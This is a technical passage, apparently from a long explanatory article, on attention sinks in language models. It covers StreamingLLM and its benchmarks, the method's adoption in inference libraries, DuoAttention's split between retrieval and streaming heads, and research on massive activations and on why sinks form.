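To test how long a text the models could handle, Xiao and colleagues joined the 100 books of the PG19 test set into one stream and ran ten models over more than four million tokens of it. The models came from the Llama-2, Falcon, Pythia and MPT families and had between 2.8 and 70 billion parameters. Perplexity stayed level except for fluctuations at the boundaries between books.

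Once the cache is full, the model always has the same number of tokens in view, at the same positions, whether it has read five thousand tokens or four million. If errors don't build up in the first few tens of thousands of tokens, there is little reason to expect them later, so the four-million figure is less dramatic than it sounds. The runs show that a model can keep producing text indefinitely, but it can no longer access tokens that have left the cache. Xiao and colleagues summarize this in their slides as "Non-stop chatting ≠ Infinite context".

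A test with chat models better shows how much the fix helps users. Xiao and colleagues joined the science questions of the ARC benchmark into one continuous stream and had Llama-2 chat models answer them with a cache of 1,024 tokens. The table gives the percentage of exact answers on the easier question set.

| Model | Each question on its own | Stream, window attention | Stream, StreamingLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
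| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 71.25 | 3.58 | 71.34 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 78.16 | 0.25 | 80.89 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 91.29 | 0.12 | 91.37 |

Window attention scored far below guessing among the options because the models had stopped producing answers. Dense attention ran out of memory. With StreamingLLM, the models did as well as when they saw each question separately. The questions are independent, so a model needs nothing from earlier in the stream to answer them.

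A bigger cache did not reliably help. Llama-2-7B's perplexity fell from 9.73 with a total cache of 512 tokens to 9.08 with 2,048, then rose to 9.59 with 4,096. MPT-7B's perplexity rose with each increase in cache size, from 14.12 with 256 tokens to 14.99 with 2,048. Xiao and colleagues took this as a sign that the models don't make full use of the text in the cache. The largest cache that fits in memory may therefore not be the operator's best choice, at least when judged by perplexity.

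### The speed-up and its baseline

StreamingLLM generated each token up to 22.2 times as fast as the sliding window with re-computation. Xiao and colleagues measured this with Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B on a single Nvidia A6000 GPU. Both methods used about the same amount of memory. The speed advantage grows with cache size, because the time per token increases linearly for StreamingLLM and quadratically for re-computation.

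The comparison leaves out plain window attention, the method that StreamingLLM fixes. StreamingLLM is no faster than plain window attention because both do almost the same work per token. Xiao and colleagues compared it with re-computation because that was the only other method with acceptable quality on long texts.

Re-computation after every token also does more work than a fixed window requires. An operator could instead let the cache fill up, drop the older half of the text, reprocess the rest, and generate several hundred more tokens before repeating the process. The later version of *LM-Infinite* compares its method with this kind of repeated truncation over 10,000 generated tokens. LM-Infinite needed less than a quarter of the computational overhead to produce text of similar quality, judged by its overlap with the original continuation. Since StreamingLLM works in much the same way,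 a sensible operator would probably have seen a gain closer to around four times than to 22. Truncation also removes half of the model's recent context each time, and the effect of this doesn't show up in averages.

### Training a model with its own sink

StreamingLLM makes use of a sink that the model acquired by accident. Xiao and colleagues also asked whether a developer could provide one on purpose. They trained three models of 160 million parameters from scratch, using the code and most of the settings of the Pythia models:

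- an ordinary model
- a "zero sink" model with softmax-off-by-one, equivalent to an extra token of zeros
- a model with a learnable sink token, the same trained vector at the start of every training text

They trained another model with two learnable sink tokens. The table shows perplexity on one PG19 book for different numbers of initial tokens kept in a 1,024-token cache. For the models with learnable sinks, the initial tokens include the sink tokens, which are counted first.

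| Model | 0 kept | 1 kept | 2 kept | 4 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Zero sink | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| One learnable sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |
| Two learnable sink tokens | 1,262 | 25.73 | 18.05 | 18.05 |

The model with one learnable sink token needs only that token, and adding initial tokens doesn't improve its performance. The ordinary model needs two initial tokens to recover fully, although one restores most of its performance.

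Softmax-off-by-one did worse than Miller had hoped. If the imaginary zero token counts as the first token kept, as the learnable token does, then the zero sink alone gives a perplexity of 19.90, and the model still needs some real initial tokens to reach 18.01. The perplexity of 29,214 would then come from removing the extra 1 from the denominator of a model trained with it. The zero sink probably does worse because its logit is always 0. A head can raise a learnable token's logit by matching its query to that token's key, but with the zero sink it has to push every other logit down.

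The sink token did not harm the model in ordinary use. Training loss followed a similar curve with and without it, and accuracy was 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points higher on all seven standard benchmarks. Each kind of model was trained only once, so gains that small could easily be chance. Adding a second sink token did not help on most of the benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues recommended that developers put a sink token in all their training texts, but they had tested this only on models with 160 million parameters, less than a fortieth of the size of the smallest Llama 2.

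A model trained with a sink token also comes to depend on it. When the cache kept no initial tokens, perplexity rose from about 18 to 27.87 in the ordinary model and to 1,235 in the model with one sink token. The model trained with two sink tokens depended on both, and its perplexity was 25.73 when the cache kept only the first. Training with a sink token seems to concentrate in that token a job that an ordinary model spreads across more tokens. A developer who adds one therefore has to make sure that every program running the model keeps it in the cache.

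## Sink tokens in inference software and cache compression

Keeping the first four tokens in the cache requires changing only the inference software, whereas adding a sink token in training requires a new model. Developers began making the software change within weeks of the StreamingLLM paper.

### Adoption from October 2023

Intel was the first to adopt StreamingLLM, according to MIT HAN Lab, Xiao's research group. In October 2023, Intel added it to Extension for Transformers, its library for running language models on Intel hardware. Users could then generate text continuously on an ordinary processor with three extra lines of code. In December, researchers from Carnegie Mellon, the University of Washington and the company OctoAI demonstrated endless generation on an iPhone.

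Phones benefit most from a small cache, and a 1,024-token cache for Llama-2-7B takes up only 0.54 GB. Xiao and colleagues also list MLC LLM, a project for running models on phones and other consumer devices, among the adopters. The evidence that the method is used by Intel and on the iPhone comes from its inventors. Hugging Face and NVIDIA confirm their own adoption in their documentation.

A separate package, attention_sinks, offered the method to users of Transformers, a widely used library for running open models that Hugging Face maintains. Users only had to import their model from attention_sinks instead of transformers. Hugging Face's *Attention Sinks in LLMs for endless fluency* describes chat models that use the method to stay fluent over hundreds of prompts with constant memory use.

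The method then became part of Transformers itself in version 4.36.0. The release notes announce SinkCache, which implements the StreamingLLM paper, and a new design that lets users choose between types of cache. At first, this design worked only for Llama and models with a similar architecture, such as Mistral and Phi. Unlike an ordinary cache, which only adds tokens, a sink cache also has to delete tokens from the middle and correct the positions of the rest. In a commit message displayed on SemanticDiff, the developers were still checking whether SinkCache could conveniently share one update method with the other caches.

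TensorRT-LLM is NVIDIA's library for serving models on its own processors. According to its *Release Notes*, version 0.8.0 added StreamingLLM support for Llama models, and version 0.9.0 added a setting to turn it on when loading a model.

Hobbyists also got StreamingLLM, through a switch in text-generation-webui, a program for running models at home. According to the help text in a copy of the code hosted by Hack Liberty, the switch avoids reprocessing the whole prompt whenever old chat messages drop out of a full context. Reprocessing could mean a long wait on a slow home computer, so this may be the clearest case of a user noticing the benefit.

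Transformers, TensorRT-LLM and text-generation-webui quickly adopted StreamingLLM as an option that users had to turn on. Release notes don't show how many people used it.

### Text that leaves the cache is gone

StreamingLLM keeps a model fluent but does not increase the amount of text it can use. Xiao and colleagues built a test called StreamEval, in which a chat model reads a stream of new information and gets a question every ten lines. The answer is always 20 lines back. Models with StreamingLLM kept reasonable accuracy as the input approached 120,000 tokens, while dense attention and window attention both failed much earlier.

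Each line has 23 tokens, so the answer was 460 tokens back and always inside the cache. In another version of the test, the answer was further back. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct, a variant of Llama 2 adapted to texts of 32,000 tokens, with four cache sizes. Each percentage comes from 100 samples of 100 questions.

| Distance to the answer, in tokens | Cache of 2,048 | Cache of 4,096 | Cache of 8,192 | Cache of 16,384 |
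|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 85.80 | 84.60 | 81.15 | 77.65 |
| 1,840 | 75.30 | 77.15 | 76.40 | 73.80 |
| 2,300 | 0 | 61.60 | 50.10 | 40.50 |
| 3,450 | 0 | 68.20 | 58.30 | 38.45 |
| 4,600 | 0 | 0 | 62.75 | 46.90 |
| 9,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45.70 |
| 13,800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28.50 |
| 18,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a cache of 2,048 tokens, accuracy is 75% when the answer is 1,840 tokens back and zero when it is 2,300 tokens back. Some trace of evicted text could survive, because the model computed the keys and values of later tokens while the older text was still in the cache. Any such trace is evidently too weak for the model to recover exact facts like these.

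A larger cache lets the model use text from further back, but beyond 4,096 tokens each increase lowers accuracy at distances the smaller cache already covered. At a distance of 3,450 tokens, accuracy falls from 68% with a 4,096-token cache to 38% with a 16,384-token cache. An operator whose users ask mostly about recent messages may therefore do better with a small cache, as the earlier perplexity results also suggested.

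Xiao and colleagues also ran six tasks from LongBench, a collection of question-answering and summarization tasks on long documents. By default, the benchmark truncates each input for Llama-2-7B-Chat to its first 1,750 and last 1,750 tokens. StreamingLLM with four initial tokens and 3,496 recent ones scored lower than this truncation on all six tasks. On questions about stories, for example, StreamingLLM scored 11.6 and truncation scored 18.7. When StreamingLLM kept the first 1,750 tokens instead of four, it scored within about one point of truncation on every task.

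The opening of a prompt often contains information the model needs, such as task instructions. Four sink tokens are enough to keep the model fluent, but they preserve almost none of those instructions. An operator who runs an assistant this way would have to keep the whole opening prompt in the cache, not only the sink tokens.

### DuoAttention: a full cache for some heads only

StreamingLLM restricts every head to the same few tokens. A year later, in *DuoAttention*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that can work without the rest of the text. They wanted models to handle about a million tokens, roughly the length of the Harry Potter series or a three-minute video (at 24 frames per second and 256 tokens per frame). At that length, Llama-3-8B's cache takes up 137 GB, more than an 80 GB GPU can hold.

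DuoAttention first looks at single heads in a Llama 2 model as it processes "The best fruit is orange. What is the best fruit? Orange." At the second "best fruit", one head attends strongly to the first. Another attends almost entirely to the start of the text and the latest words. The paper calls the first type retrieval heads and the second type streaming heads. Hiding the middle of a long text from the retrieval heads left the model unable to repeat a passkey placed there, but hiding it from the streaming heads made little difference.

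DuoAttention sorts attention heads by how much the model's output changes when a head attends only to sink tokens and recent tokens.

1. **Add a gate to each head.** Every key-value head gets a number α between 0 and 1, which starts at 1 and blends two versions of the head's output:

   output = α × (attention to all tokens) + (1 − α) × (attention to sinks and recent tokens)

2. **Train the gates and nothing else.** The training texts are long passages with ten random 32-word passkeys hidden in them, which the model has to repeat at the end. The loss compares the model's final hidden states on the passkeys with those of the unmodified model:

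   loss = (squared difference from the unmodified model) + 0.05 × Σ|α|

3. **Turn the gates into a yes-or-no choice.** Heads with α above a threshold become retrieval heads, and all others become streaming heads. The operator sets the threshold by deciding what share of heads may keep a full cache.

4. **Run the model with two caches per layer.** One holds all tokens for the retrieval heads. The other has a fixed size and holds only the sinks and the recent tokens for the streaming heads.

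The second term of the loss pulls every gate towards zero, so only the gates of heads the model needs to recall the passkeys stay high. Llama-2-7B has just 1,024 gates, one for each of the 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. Training takes 2,000 steps, or several hours on eight GPUs.

Ordinary text would make a poor training set because a head that retrieves distant information would rarely affect the loss. In tests on a Mistral model, gates trained on passkeys identified retrieval heads much better than gates trained on ordinary text. They also did better than selection by attention patterns, which some earlier methods used. Attention weights don't reflect the value vectors, so the weights are especially misleading for sinks.

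The method needs the sink tokens. Xiao, Tang and colleagues found that the gates identified retrieval heads poorly if the restricted view contained only the first tokens or only the recent ones. In tests on long texts, they kept 64 sink tokens, more than StreamingLLM does, and 256 recent tokens. On the Mistral model, performance levelled off at 16 sink tokens and 64 recent tokens.

### Memory, speed and accuracy

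To match the accuracy of full attention, Llama-2-7B needed a full cache in a quarter of its heads and Llama-3-8B needed one in half. This is probably because several query heads in Llama-3-8B share each set of keys and values, so if even one query head retrieves distant information, the whole group needs the full cache. The table gives the largest savings on an Nvidia A100, compared with full attention.

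| Measure | Llama-2-7B, 25% of heads full | Llama-3-8B, 50% of heads full |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in memory when generating | 2.55× | 1.67× |
| Speed-up when generating | 2.18× | 1.50× |
| Reduction in memory when reading the prompt | 2.38× | 1.53× |
| Speed-up when reading the prompt | 1.73× | 1.63× |

Llama-2-7B keeps the full-length cache for a quarter of its heads, which shrinks the cache to about a quarter of its usual size and limits the memory savings to 4×. Llama-3-8B keeps it for half of its heads, so the limit is 2×. The actual savings are smaller because the model's weights also take up memory. The savings when reading the prompt come from processing it in chunks. After each chunk, the streaming heads keep only the sinks and the latest tokens, so their work grows linearly with the prompt's length instead of quadratically.

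Xiao, Tang and colleagues also fitted 3.3 million tokens for Llama-3-8B on a single 80 GB A100, 6.4 times as many as with full attention at 16 bits. Most of that gain comes from quantizing the cache to 4 bits per number, which makes it four times smaller, while DuoAttention makes it only about two times smaller. The full caches still grow with every token, so DuoAttention can't run indefinitely in constant memory as StreamingLLM can.

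The next table compares methods limited to half of the usual cache in Llama-3-70B. The tests are MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), MBPP (short programming problems) and MT-Bench (chat answer quality, scored out of 10). H2O and TOVA are earlier methods that discard tokens based on the attention they receive from queries.

| Method | MMLU | MBPP | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 79.38% | 47.85% | 8.93 |
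| H2O | 79.26% | 32.12% | 7.16 |
| TOVA | 79.15% | 36.09% | 7.96 |
| StreamingLLM | 77.46% | 5.57% | 5.41 |
| DuoAttention | 79.35% | 47.09% | 9.14 |

These are short tasks, yet StreamingLLM solves almost none of the programming problems, presumably because part of the problem statement is no longer in the cache. DuoAttention loses less than one point. Its slightly higher score on MT-Bench is probably noise.

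On Needle-in-a-Haystack, which hides a sentence in a long text and asks for it later, DuoAttention found the answer at every depth in texts of up to about a million tokens, while the rival methods failed. The test closely resembles the passkey task used to train the gates, so this result deserves some caution. Xiao, Tang and colleagues also had to modify H2O and TOVA, whose original designs don't support long texts. LongBench is a fairer test because it uses natural documents and varied tasks. On it, DuoAttention was about as accurate as full attention on most tasks and had a higher average score than the other compressed caches.

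### Other rules for choosing tokens

H2O and TOVA choose which tokens to keep by the attention they receive instead of their position. H2O predates StreamingLLM, which cites it, so it can't have relied on the sink finding. But a rule that keeps the tokens with the most attention will tend to keep the sink anyway, since the first token often receives more than half of the attention.

Such rules discard tokens before the next question is known, so they may drop a sentence that has received little attention so far but that a user asks about later. DuoAttention keeps every token in the retrieval heads, so it doesn't require predicting which tokens will matter, only which heads will use distant text. A head's role seems to vary much less between texts than the importance of a particular sentence does.

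FastGen and RazorAttention also treat some heads differently from others, but both classify heads by their attention patterns. FastGen's analysis of those patterns needs memory that grows with the square of the text length. In the comparison by Xiao, Tang and colleagues, FastGen ran out of memory on texts longer than 24,000 tokens with Llama-2-7B and 32,000 with Llama-3-8B.

MInference processes long prompts faster by computing only part of the attention, and one of its patterns covers only the first tokens and a window of recent ones. It keeps the full cache, so it doesn't save memory or time during generation.

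### What happened to SinkCache

By 2026, Hugging Face had dropped SinkCache from its main library, Transformers. The *Cache strategies* guide for version 5.8.1 compares three types of cache: one that grows with the text, one with a fixed maximum size and one that stores numbers at lower precision. Users can still load SinkCache separately as community code. When its *sink_cache* page was a few months old, it showed one contributor, five commits and one like, which doesn't suggest heavy use.

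TensorRT-LLM seems to have lost StreamingLLM support along with its original TensorRT backend. In version 1.0, NVIDIA made a new PyTorch-based architecture the default and removed the old documentation. The notes for a release candidate of version 1.3 refer to the removal of the original backend. StreamingLLM support dates from the time of that backend, and the release notes for versions 1.0 to 1.2 don't mention a replacement.

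Current software mostly handles long conversations by keeping the full cache and reducing the GPU memory or computation it requires. The Transformers library can move every layer's cache except the current one's to the computer's main memory, and fetch each back shortly before the model needs it. This slows generation a little but loses no text. The library can also store keys and values in 2, 4 or 8 bits. Both Transformers and TensorRT-LLM can reuse the cache of an earlier prompt, so a chatbot doesn't have to process the whole conversation again at each turn.

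Some models also limit cache size by design. Mistral and Gemma 2 have layers with sliding-window attention, and Llama 4 has layers that attend within fixed chunks. In those layers, the cache stops growing once it reaches the window or chunk size.

These changes have reduced the need for StreamingLLM in its original form. It solved a pressing problem for models trained on contexts of 4,000 tokens, which a long chat could exceed. By 2024, some open models had contexts of a million tokens, and the harder problem for their users was fitting the cache into memory without discarding earlier text. StreamingLLM still suits a device with little memory that processes a stream in which only recent text matters.

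## Why sinks form and what they do

StreamingLLM's success left open whether the first tokens provide positional information, as Han and colleagues thought, or absorb excess attention, as Xiao and colleagues thought. Researchers have since traced how sinks form in several models and found that the process usually starts with a massive activation, an internal value thousands of times larger than its neighbours.

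### From a massive activation to a fixed key

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran short sentences through Llama-2-7B and examined the residual stream in a middle layer. At most four of about 40,000 activations were massive. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. The massive activations were always in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly in the output of layer 2 and barely changed until layer 30.

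The location of massive activations varies among other models. In Llama-2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, they occur only at the first token. In Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Falcon-40B, they also occur at various punctuation marks and words such as "and" and "of". This gives some support to the guess that Falcon-7B copes better than Llama-2-7B without its first tokens because it has other sinks, though the evidence comes from the larger Falcon-40B.

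Before a layer computes queries, keys and values, it normalizes each token's vector. Llama models divide every entry by the root of the average squared entry, then multiply it by a learned scale factor gᵢ:

xᵢ → gᵢ × xᵢ / √(average of all xⱼ²)

If one entry in a 4,096-entry vector is 2,500 and the rest are around 0.2, normalization divides every entry by about 2,500/√4,096 ≈ 39. Before the scale factors are applied, the large entry becomes 64 and the others about 0.005. Those other entries held what the model had computed about the word, and almost nothing of them is left. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in Llama-2-7B at the layer where the sink appears. With the scale factors included, the first token's largest entry was 1.26 and the others averaged 0.0048.

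Multiplying such a vector by the key matrix gives roughly a fixed multiple of one row of that matrix. The first token therefore has nearly the same key in every text, and training can align the queries with it.

Gu, Pang and colleagues checked this alignment in Llama-3-8B in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024). Apart from the division by √d, a logit is the length of the query times the length of the key times the cosine of the angle between them. They found that the first token's key is unusually short, but its direction is so close to that of the queries that its logit is still the highest. Normalization removes the size of a massive activation and leaves only its direction, so the activation attracts attention through its direction rather than its size.

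The first token's value vector is also much shorter than those of other tokens, which favours Xiao and colleagues' explanation. However, its contribution isn't exactly zero. Sun and colleagues found that the sink tokens in Llama-2-7B add nearly the same vector at every position, and a very similar one in different texts. They call this an implicit bias, a constant that the model adds regardless of its input.

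To test whether the model depends on this constant, Sun and colleagues changed the massive activations at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run normally. Setting them to zero raised Llama-2-13B's perplexity on PG19 from 7.16 to 4,759. Evicting the first tokens from the same model's cache does similar damage. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. Replacing each massive activation with its average over 100 texts left perplexity at 7.16, so the model needs these values to be present but does not need them to vary with the text.

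### Why the first token

Li and colleagues trace the massive activation to the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so each head's output there is a single value vector. At later positions, the output is an average of several value vectors, and averaging unrelated vectors brings the result closer to their common mean. In an early layer of Llama-2-7B, with random tokens as input, the outputs at the first position varied far more than those at later positions.

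Next, in the feed-forward network, the first token's unaveraged vector strongly activates a few neurons with exceptionally large weights, which Li and colleagues call super neurons. One of them sends most of its output into a handful of dimensions, including dimension 2533, one of the two in which Sun and colleagues had found Llama-2-7B's massive activations.

Li and colleagues tested the account by creating sinks elsewhere. They blocked a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it, and it became a new sink. They also left the mask alone and exaggerated how far the token's attention output o lay from the mean μ:

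o′ = μ + λ(o − μ)

As λ increased, the token again became a sink. Multiplying the whole vector o by λ did not have this effect, so a longer vector is not enough. Both interventions also worked in Llama-3-8B.

These experiments are good evidence that an unaveraged vector can start the process in Llama models, but calling the cause "variance" is less convincing. Variance describes how a vector differs between texts, and if a model puts the same start marker before every text, its first-token vector never varies. Li and colleagues used random tokens for this reason. Models with a fixed start marker still form sinks, so the cause is presumably the unusual direction of the first token's vector.

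The account does explain an odd result from Gu and colleagues. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. With random tokens as input, 75% to 91% of heads in Mistral-7B and two Llama models had one. With a single token repeated throughout, none did. Attention averages values, and averaging identical values changes nothing, so every copy has the same vector as the first token, including its massive activations, and the attention spreads over all of them. GPT2-XL still had sinks in 62% of its heads because it adds a different learned vector at each position, so the copies differ.

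Those position vectors are central to how GPT-2 forms its sink. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters. GPT-2 also adds a learned constant, the query bias, to every query. The dot product of this bias with a token's key raises or lowers that token's logit by the same amount for all queries. In the first layer, the feed-forward network turns the position vector of the first token into massive activations in three dimensions. The key matrices of later layers turn these into keys that line up with the query bias, so every later token tends to attend to the first position, whatever its own content.

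They disrupted each part in turn on 300 examples of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. The table gives the average share of attention on the first position in layers 4 to 11, measured from the second half of each example.

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Query biases set to zero | 25.1% |
| First position's vector replaced by the second's | 1.7% |
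| All position vectors removed | 9.9% |
| All feed-forward networks skipped | 28.3% |
| Key weights set to zero in the three massive dimensions | 36.7% |
| Key weights set to zero in three random dimensions | 56.3% |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 56.1% |

The last row confirms that the identity of the first token hardly matters. Replacing the first position's vector in GPT-2 almost eliminates the sink, even though the first token still attends only to itself, so Li and colleagues' account can't fully explain sinks in every model. The causal mask alone evidently isn't enough in GPT-2, although it has to distinguish the first token in Llama models, which have no such position vectors.

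Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that each part of the GPT-2 circuit is missing from at least one other model that still has sinks. Many models have no query bias, for instance, and Gu and colleagues found sinks in about 20% of the heads of a small model with no position encoding. If training produces sinks through different mechanisms in different models, the sinks probably serve some purpose. The circuit doesn't show what that purpose is, and Ran-Milo and colleagues don't claim it does.

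### What happens in training

To find out when sinks form, Gu and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters. In their standard setting, sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, and about 18% of heads had one at the end of training. Lower learning rates made sinks appear later and less clearly, and they did not form when there was too little training data.

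The sink's position depended on the training data. When every training text had the same token in second or third place, the sink moved to that token. In models trained with sliding-window attention, the sink was on the first token of the whole text and typically not on the oldest token in the window. This fits the collapse of window caches, in which the oldest surviving token does not become the sink.

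If a sink is a roundabout way to make a fixed key, then supplying such a key directly should make the massive activations unnecessary. Sun and colleagues tested this by training a small GPT-2 with an additional learned key k′ and value v′ in each head:

softmax(Q[K; k′]ᵀ/√d) [V; v′]

The brackets mean that the head adds k′ to its list of keys and v′ to its list of values. This is essentially the add_bias_kv option that PyTorch already offered. The new model performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and a GPT-2 with a learnable sink token, but it was the only one of the three without massive activations. A sink token passes through the layers like any other token, so the model still has to build a large activation to give it a distinctive key, whereas k′ provides that key directly.

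Gu and colleagues then separated the effect of the key from that of the value. The table shows the percentage of heads with a sink at each place and the loss on held-out text.

| What each head gets in addition | Sink on the added entry | Sink on the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Learned key and learned value | 72.8% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0% | 3.72 |
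| Learned constant added to the output | – | 17.5% | 3.73 |

An added key with its value fixed at zero takes over the sink completely, and the model performs as well as one that can learn the value. So the constant that Sun and colleagues observed in the output is probably a side effect that the model doesn't need. When Gu and colleagues gave the added key a large fixed value instead, only 1.5% of heads in one model had a sink there, and 25.9% had one on the first token again. The sink evidently forms where it can add the least to the output.

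They also tested the sum-to-one constraint directly by replacing softmax in one model with a sigmoid applied to each logit separately, without dividing by the sum, so that all the weights could be close to zero. The share of heads with a sink fell from 18.2% to 0.4%. Dividing the sigmoid weights by their sum raised the share to 30.2%, which isolates normalization as the cause. The losses were nearly the same, at 3.73 with softmax, 3.70 with unnormalized sigmoid weights and 3.74 with normalized sigmoid weights.

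In a model with a billion parameters, replacing softmax with unnormalized sigmoid attention reduced the share from 45.1% to 2.5%, and massive activations did not appear. The loss was slightly worse, at 3.10 against 3.07 with softmax. That is still a small model, but these are the most direct experiments on the idea that heads need a sink because their weights can't all be low.

### No-ops and over-mixing

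In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found that head 26 in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B sometimes performs a no-op, as some BERT heads do. The head is dormant on Wikipedia articles, where it puts its attention on the first token, but becomes active on program code from GitHub, where it attends to a variety of tokens. It would therefore look useless if it were measured only on prose.

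*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks protect a model from over-mixing. Blending information between tokens over many layers could make their vectors too similar to tell apart, or make the output hardly respond to a change in any single token. A head that attends to the sink blends in almost no information. For example, one head in Gemma 7B becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker.

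The apostrophe head is an equally good example of a no-op. The no-op and over-mixing accounts describe the same behavior but differ on its benefit. The benefit is that the head avoids adding irrelevant material to one token in the no-op account, and that the whole model keeps its tokens distinct through dozens of layers in the over-mixing account.

Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, tested whether spreading attention more evenly makes tokens more alike, since a head's value and output matrices could in principle offset the blending. When they made attention uniform in Llama-3-8B's heads, the average cosine similarity between token vectors rose considerably. The results were similar in three other models. In roughly half of the heads, the matrices met a condition under which more even attention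 always increases similarity. Few heads met the condition for the opposite effect.

This supports the premise of the over-mixing account, but only for one attention step at a time. Súkeník and colleagues also enlarged each head's contribution to match the residual stream, as a stand-in for the combined effect of all the heads in a layer. The test therefore doesn't show how severe the effect would be in a complete model.

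A head could also prevent mixing without a sink by attending only to the token it is processing, a pattern called diagonal attention. Súkeník and colleagues found that 9.5% of heads in Gemma 7B put at least 40% of their attention on their own token, but only 0.6% did in Llama 3.1 8B. Over-mixing alone can't explain why sinks are so much more common than diagonal attention.

They propose that a sink is easier to represent than diagonal attention. A sink needs all queries to match one key, while diagonal attention needs each query to match its own key and no other. In a simplified case with T unrelated tokens after the start marker, the penalty on the query and key weights grows with √(T + 1) for a sink and with T + 1 for diagonal attention. With 99 tokens, the sink's penalty is a tenth as large.

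Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which should favour the attention pattern that needs smaller weights. Results from Gu and colleagues only partly support this. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of heads with sinks from 18% to 41%, but 15% had them with no weight decay at all. Under the simpler no-op account, heads use sinks because attending to a sink adds almost nothing to the residual stream, whereas attending to their own token still adds that token's value.

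### Massive activations and compressed representations

Earlier researchers had noticed that token vectors in the middle layers of a model seem compressed, with most of their total size along a few directions. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, attribute both this and the sinks to massive activations. Their proof compares the squared length M of the first token's vector with the sum R of the squared lengths of all the others. The strongest direction must account for at least this share of the total:

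(M + αR) / (M + R)

Here α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. The direction of the first token's vector captures all of M and a fraction α of R, and the strongest direction captures at least as much. If the first vector has length 1,000 and there are 1,000 others of length 1, M is 1,000,000 and R is 1,000. The strongest direction then captures at least 99.9% of M + R, even if α is zero.

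In six models, the long first-token vector, the sinks and the compression appeared in the same layers. To test for a causal link, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first feed-forward network of Llama-3-8B adds at the start marker. The share of heads with sinks fell from 85–100% per layer to zero. The entropy, which is low when a few directions dominate, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. This is strong evidence that massive activations cause the sinks in this model.

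The compression finding doesn't show that ordinary tokens lose information. The calculation includes the sink token, whose enormous vector dominates the total however varied the other vectors are. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that αR stays small beside M in the compressed layers, so most of the measured compression comes from the massive activation.

They also suggest that models mix information in the early layers, mostly stop mixing in the middle layers, and refine their predictions in the last layers. Sinks concentrated in the middle layers would be consistent with both this suggestion and the over-mixing account, but the theorem doesn't prove either.

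### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that a softmax model must form an attention sink to solve some tasks. In the task he studied, every text begins with a start marker and contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start marker, and at all other positions it must output zero. As a one-layer model's error approaches zero, its attention to the start marker approaches 100% at every non-trigger position, except in a vanishing share of texts.

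The proof works by contradiction. It assumes that at some non-trigger position the head gives noticeable weight to an ordinary token. The output there has to be close to zero, so the token's value vector must be close to zero too. (The proof uses short texts so that several large values can't cancel each other out.) But the head uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where the average depends on that token's value. Two texts that differ only in this token would then get almost the same output, although their correct averages differ. Only the start marker can have a value of zero without making the average wrong.

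The result changes if the model uses ReLU attention, which sets negative logits to zero and doesn't force the weights to add up to one. Ran-Milo constructed a one-layer model of this kind that solves the task perfectly with no attention on the start marker. When he trained small models on texts of 16 tokens, those with softmax developed sinks and those with ReLU did not. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' results for sigmoid attention in real language models.

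The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Every text has a start marker without any content of its own.
- Fixed entries in each vector identify the start marker, the trigger and the ordinary tokens.
- The contents of the other tokens are independent random draws from a continuous distribution.
- The error is the largest on any possible text, not the average.
- The model consists only of attention layers, without feed-forward networks or residual connections.

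For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. It doesn't identify the layer, and one head in a trained four-layer model had no sink. Súkeník and colleagues add that the proof requires a strong assumption, that any two tokens that can occur together in a text can also occur directly after the start marker. They prove a more general version for a single head without this assumption. It assumes instead that the start marker's value is zero and that the token vectors meet certain geometric conditions, which held in the pretrained models they checked.

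A larger limitation is that the task itself requires an output of zero. The theorem therefore shows that a softmax head needs a sink if it has to output zero, but not that language models need such heads. The heads in Llama-2-7B and Gemma 7B that switch on and off suggest that language models do need them.

An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests otherwise. They trained models of 152 million parameters in which a normalization step rescales each head's output to a standard size, so a head can't limit its contribution by producing a small output. These models had much weaker sinks than ordinary models, yet their loss was lower in all four training runs. A head in these models might still be able to contribute almost nothing, if it can produce a fixed vector that the output matrix maps to nearly zero.

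## May 2025: gates on the output of attention

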